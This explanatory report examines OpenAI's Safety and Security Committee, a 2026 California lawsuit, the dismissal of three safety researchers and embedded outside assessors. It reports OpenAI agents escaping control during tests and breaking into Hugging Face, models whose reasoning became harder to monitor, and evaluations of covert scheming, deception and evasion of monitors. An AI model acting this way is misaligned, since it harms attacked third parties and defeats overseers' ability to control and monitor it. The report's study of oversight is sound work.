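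As part of his case, Bonta alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to his investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27, Xinhua reported. The two totals may not count the same things, and some incidents may have been trivial. But the difference raises the question of how many incidents the SSC knew about, since it was supposed to receive regular briefings. If its members knew about all of them, they accepted a public account that left out most, and if they knew about only 27, executives were telling them no more than they told the public.

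California Attorney General Bonta and OpenAI also seem to differ on how the company learned of the July attack. Bonta writes in the complaint that, by OpenAI's own claim, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it. In its published accounts, OpenAI wrote that its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and that it connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. By then Hugging Face had announced the intrusion, though without naming OpenAI's models as the cause. This affects the committee too, because management can brief it only on what management knows.

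OpenAI rejects the idea that it was unusually careless. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that company spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press the suit appeared to single OpenAI out over a problem every major AI developer had identified. Pusateri also pointed to OpenAI's technical reports and stronger safeguards. He has a point about disclosure, since OpenAI published a lot about the incident, much of it unflattering. He did not mention the SSC in the passages Boone quoted.

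The fines could be small, depending on how a court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation, so they would owe a total of $400,000 if a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted, for instance, the number of people OpenAI misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he is challenging, and he wants a judge to order changes to how the company operates. Such an order could limit training and testing as well as releases.

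Whatever its legal basis, the suit may also bring out evidence about the committee. Each side in a civil case can demand relevant documents from the other, and the SSC's papers from May to September are relevant to whether OpenAI had proper oversight. OpenAI would probably ask the court to keep them confidential, and it might settle first. If Kolter had to testify under oath, he could find it harder to decline a question than in an interview.

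### What missing vetoes can prove

The public record does not show whether the SSC is a rubber stamp. In more than two years, nobody outside OpenAI has learned of a release that it blocked. But a strong committee could easily have the same record if executives censor themselves, as Aghion and Tirole warn, and fix a model before asking for approval. Executives may also give way in private when the committee objects, and confidentiality would hide that.

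A calculation with invented numbers shows how little the missing vetoes prove. Suppose an observer begins with even odds that the SSC is a rubber stamp or a strong body. A rubber stamp would certainly produce no public veto, so the probability of seeing none is 1. For a strong body, let that probability be 0.8. The chance that the committee is a rubber stamp is then

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 56%.

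The observer has moved from 50% to 56% after two years of watching.

The 0.8 probability of no public veto from a strong committee would follow if the committee had a 50% chance of forcing at least one delay during the period and outsiders had a 40% chance of hearing about it, because the chance of a public veto would then be 50% × 40%, or 20%. Kolter's confidentiality rule lowers the chance that outsiders would hear about a delay. If that chance were only 10%, the probability of no public veto from a strong committee would be 0.95, and the observer would end at 51%.

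The tenth quiet release in a row adds very little to the evidence from the first that the committee is a rubber stamp, because the same confidentiality rule covers all ten and the same executives have learned what the committee will accept. Counting each release as a new, independent chance for outsiders to learn of a veto would overstate the evidence. If one quiet release has a probability of 0.8 under a strong committee, ten independent ones would have a probability of only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, which would put the chance of a rubber stamp at 90%.

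Evidence of a forced delay would be far more informative. Suppose the committee's papers became public through the lawsuit and showed that it had made the executives postpone a release against their wishes. The chance of finding such a case might be 0.5 for a strong body and 0.05 for a rubber stamp, since even a passive committee may insist on something once. Starting again from even odds, the chance that the SSC is strong would be

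(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 91%.

If the papers recorded no forced delay, the chance that the committee is a rubber stamp would rise to 66% (0.95 ÷ 1.45). That is a bigger change than the public silence can justify, but still far from proof, because a committee that everyone respects may never have to force a delay.

The pauses of 2026 don't count as forced delays in this sense. They are well documented, but a company whose agents had just broken into another firm would probably have paused under either kind of committee. If the chance of a pause was 0.9 in both cases, learning that one happened doesn't change the odds of which kind OpenAI has. A disagreement between the committee and OpenAI's executives would be informative, and Astra is the most likely place to find one. OpenAI could settle much of the question by publishing three dates: when its executives first wanted to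 release Astra, when the SSC received the test results, and when the committee agreed.

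## Whom the committee hears from: a new director, dismissed researchers and outside assessors

The Safety and Security Committee needs test results to judge a model like Astra, and under OpenAI's published rules most of these reach it through management. In September 2026 the committee gained a member with the expertise to question those results. A few weeks later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who knew some of its problems first-hand. In November it agreed to let four outside organisations work inside the company, and at least one of them can report its findings directly to the committee.

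### Paul Christiano joins the committee

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and developers train it on those judgements. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and then worked on testing advanced models for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the nonprofit's board and becoming an observer on the business's board.

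When the OpenAI Foundation announced the appointment, it named only Christiano and Zico Kolter, the chair, as committee members. If nobody else has joined or left since September 2024, the full membership is Kolter, Christiano, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Machine learning researchers would then hold two of the five seats, up from one of four, and a vote of all the members could no longer end in a tie. Kolter has studied how outsiders get past a model's safeguards, while Christiano has studied how to make a model pursue the goals its developers intended, a problem closer to what went wrong at OpenAI that summer.

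On the day he was appointed a director, Christiano wrote in a public statement that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stressed that these were subjective beliefs. Together the figures imply a risk of about 6% a year in the second and third years, up from 4% in the first.

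He gave two reasons. The first was that AI systems may soon be able to do all the work of AI research, which OpenAI had predicted could happen within 18 months. Each improvement could then speed up the next. The second was that developers train AI agents to collect as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. Christiano thought recent incidents had shown that this danger was more than theoretical.

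A director with these views is unlikely to overlook what could go wrong with a risky model. But he has only one vote, and his presence may reassure outsiders even if he changes nothing. He seems to have foreseen this, because he wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee can't yet meet that standard, since its proceedings are confidential. Christiano also wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the other members and OpenAI's leaders took the risks, but outsiders can't verify that either.

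He is still a senior adviser at CAISI, which also works with OpenAI, and will recuse himself there from everything related to the company and from all model evaluations. The recusal is a sensible way to avoid a conflict of interest, but it also means he can't use his government work to find out what federal testers have learned about OpenAI's models. He has to rely on what reaches the committee, although he can ask better questions about it than most directors could.

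### The dismissal of three researchers

*The Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The *Journal* later named them as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), a blog's summary of the coverage, quotes OpenAI's statement that the researchers had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information".

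All three had worked on matters within the committee's remit. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, when it investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's invitation. He had also helped investigate why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured documents in which developers argue that a model or training run is safe enough. Balesni tested models for misaligned behaviour and had helped found Apollo Research, another nonprofit evaluator.

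The following week the researchers published a letter explaining each case separately. Korbak had dealt with METR while OpenAI was still developing its policies for such an investigation, and had tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni was working on commitments between AI companies not to build models whose reasoning nobody can monitor. This required him to talk to outsiders, but he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared. Wang had permission to read an executive's email for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to end it, but it failed to. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

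Korbak and colleagues also denied leaking information for a news article about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They had heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but wrote that OpenAI had never raised the matter with them.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). The company gave no details. Korbak said OpenAI had told him it dismissed him for how he communicated with METR. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

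The two sides' accounts are partly compatible, because Korbak could have been doing his job and still have sent METR something that a policy prohibited. The main factual dispute is whether the policies were clear, as OpenAI maintains, or still unfinished, as the researchers wrote. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing the rules that applied to Korbak and the date it adopted them. Wang's account doesn't fit the *Journal*'s report, because she describes no contact with an outside organisation, but it does fit the word "accessing" in OpenAI's first statement.

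OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish for legal or privacy reasons. It also has a legitimate interest in controlling what information leaves the company, and outside assessors would get less access if employees could share whatever they liked. The researchers want to protect their reputations, but they described events that should have left records, such as Wang's request to the IT department and Balesni's messages to his managers, so OpenAI could expose a false account fairly easily.

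### The letter to the committee

The researchers addressed their letter to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council because these bodies "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". The researchers did not explain what the Mission Advisory Council does, and OpenAI does not appear to have published the council's membership or powers. Its name resembles that of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee, but no public document seems to connect the two.

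They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to bring safety auditors into the company, and feared that it would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. They wanted it to avoid developments that would make advanced models harder to monitor. They also asked OpenAI to set clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations and to circulate the letter inside the company.

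The researchers did not ask the committee to reinstate them or investigate their dismissal, but it could still investigate. The committee can require reports from OpenAI's leaders and could ask for the relevant policies and IT records. The directors may not need management's help to look into Balesni's case. He wrote that he had coordinated his work with board members and senior executives, so those board members should know what he told them and whether they supported the work.

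The committee does not appear to have answered the letter publicly. Its members may have investigated privately, as they do in their other work. But the researchers' main complaint was that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and a private inquiry can't reassure employees who don't know about it. Without commenting on the dismissals, the committee could have told OpenAI's staff that they don't need permission to contact its members.

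Fear among employees could reduce what the committee learns. Suppose ten employees know about a problem, and each has a 10% chance of mentioning it to a committee member. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the dismissals halve each person's chance of speaking to 5%, the chance that the committee hears of the problem falls to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. These numbers are invented, and employees' decisions aren't independent, since people often wait for a colleague to speak first. A dismissal that frightens all of them at once could therefore lower the committee's chance of hearing even further.

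OpenAI's stated reason may not prevent that fear, because even if all three broke a rule, other employees can't tell which rule it was or how to avoid breaking it. Karl Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the dismissals exposed the risks of relying on AI companies to regulate themselves.

### Can employees reach the committee safely?

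OpenAI promised in 2024 that the committee would have regular contact with safety teams, but the company has not announced a confidential way for employees to complain to the committee. Listed companies must provide one for their audit committees.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, partly fills the gap. It protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company. It also requires large AI developers to let these staff report anonymously and to share the reports with their directors at least quarterly. Such a report should reach the three committee members who are also directors of the business. Kolter should see it too, because OpenAI agreed in 2025 to give him the safety information that the business's board receives.

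This route is slow and narrow. OpenAI released Astra about four weeks after warning that the model might have reached the highest danger level, so a quarterly summary could have arrived after the launch. The Act covers catastrophic dangers and violations of the Act itself, which may not include a tester's worry that she had too little time for testing. It also doesn't give employees a general right to share confidential information with an outside evaluator like METR.

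### How outsiders tested OpenAI's models before

Outside testers had long depended on OpenAI's permission to publish. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from OpenAI's contracts with them. Testers had to submit their work for written approval before publishing it, and anything they learned from an unreleased model was confidential. By default, OpenAI gave them models it intended to release, though it offered deeper access when a test required it.

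Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) criticised the usual practice of testing a finished model shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. They also reveal little about how a company monitors the models it uses internally. Apollo wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

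On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic had announced a similar programme, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Ten days later, OpenAI published four priority areas and seven principles for the evaluators' work. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle gives OpenAI time to fix problems before evaluators publish them.

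### The four assessors and their terms

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
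| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience; some findings will be public |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, including failures that its tests and monitors missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, has preliminary agreement |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; no payment; complete findings go to the SSC |

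METR's work may be the most useful to the committee, because it covers failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. Goodfire is the least like an auditor. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared its role to contract work for OpenAI and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. If so, Goodfire clearly values its independence, but it will still be helping OpenAI's researchers improve the models it studies.

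OpenAI and each assessor agree on a subject, and OpenAI provides the relevant material, which can include unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. Transluce has described its terms in the most detail. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI must approve each staff member beforehand and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce may ask for more access during the work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce wrote that this arrangement was not comparable to "employee-like" access.

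*Conversations with employees.* Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none could read its internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

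The rule about unapproved employees is particularly harmful after the October dismissals. An employee who thinks her managers are hiding a problem would have to tell the company that she wanted to discuss it with an outsider. OpenAI can reasonably insist on approving who receives its secrets, but it could do that by approving the assessors and then letting any employee talk to them within the agreed subject.

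Apollo can publish what it learns from a conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. This improves on the 2025 contracts, which required testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything.

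OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication, which makes sense when a report describes a weakness that attackers could use before OpenAI fixes it. The delay matters less to the committee than to the public, as long as the committee gets the report immediately. Transluce has not said whether the committee will receive its findings at the same time as management or only when the report is final.

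If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first approaches its contact at the company. It can then appeal to OpenAI's executives and the SSC, and if that isn't enough, it can go to the SSC directly. This gives Transluce, an outside assessor on a six-week project, a clearer written route to the SSC than OpenAI's own safety researchers have.

Anthropic's pledge, which prompted Altman's, also specified employee-level access, according to Mowshowitz. In November METR published a report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its model development. NPR said the report had prompted concern about how close the leading companies are to letting AI build more powerful models on its own.

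### What the committee can do with the findings

Transluce will give the SSC its full, unredacted findings, which should provide the committee with evidence written by someone other than OpenAI's management. Apollo, METR and Goodfire may also be allowed to do this, but OpenAI has not clearly promised that all four can.

The right matters most for models that OpenAI uses only internally, because Transluce can't publish results about them. Suppose its staff find that an internal model deceives its testers and that OpenAI's own tests miss this. Management and the committee would learn of it, but the public would not. If management didn't fix the problem, only the committee would be in a position to object. The committee's clearest power is to halt a release, but OpenAI may not plan to release the model. The committee would then have to rely on its less certain authority over development, and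 outsiders couldn't tell whether it had tried.

An audit committee is in a stronger position than the SSC because it controls the appointment of the company's auditor. The SSC will receive at least one outside report, but OpenAI has not said that the committee chose the assessors or what they would assess. OpenAI, not the committee, decides on Transluce's requests for access unless there is an appeal. If OpenAI ends a pilot or doesn't renew it, the committee loses that source. Transluce and OpenAI intend to begin a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

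Critics focused on the gap between these terms and Altman's promise. Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Mowshowitz was pleased that OpenAI had voluntarily let capable assessors in, but agreed that the programme fell short of Altman's promise. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, defended the programme as "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Both views can be right, because OpenAI can give an assessor deep access to one training run without giving it any access to the next.

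The assessments' narrow scope probably limits the committee more than the redactions do. In Aghion and Tirole's model, suppose the committee has a 40% chance of knowing the facts from its existing sources and the executives have a 90% chance. The executives in effect decide when only they know the facts, which is 54% of the time. If assessors examine a quarter of the areas where problems might arise, and discover 60% of the facts there that the committee would otherwise miss, the committee's chance of knowing rises to 49% and the executives' share of decisions falls to 46%. If the assessors could examine every area equally well, the committee's chance would rise to 76% and the executives' share would fall to 22%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why it matters who chooses what the assessors examine.

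The committee is likely to be better informed about the subjects that OpenAI has opened to assessors, but it may be worse informed about everything else if employees have become more cautious. That would leave it worse off if the next serious problem arises somewhere nobody thought to look. In May 2026, OpenAI's own staff were the first to notice agents reaching the internet without permission, which an outside assessment of a fixed subject might have missed. Christiano can't ask about a warning that never reaches him, so the committee still needs employees who are willing to speak, even with outside assessors.

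Transluce's first report should contain some of the evidence that Christiano wanted outsiders to be able to verify. Transluce has promised to list what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If it appeals a refusal to the SSC and publishes the outcome, outsiders could see for the first time how the committee settles a disagreement with OpenAI's management.
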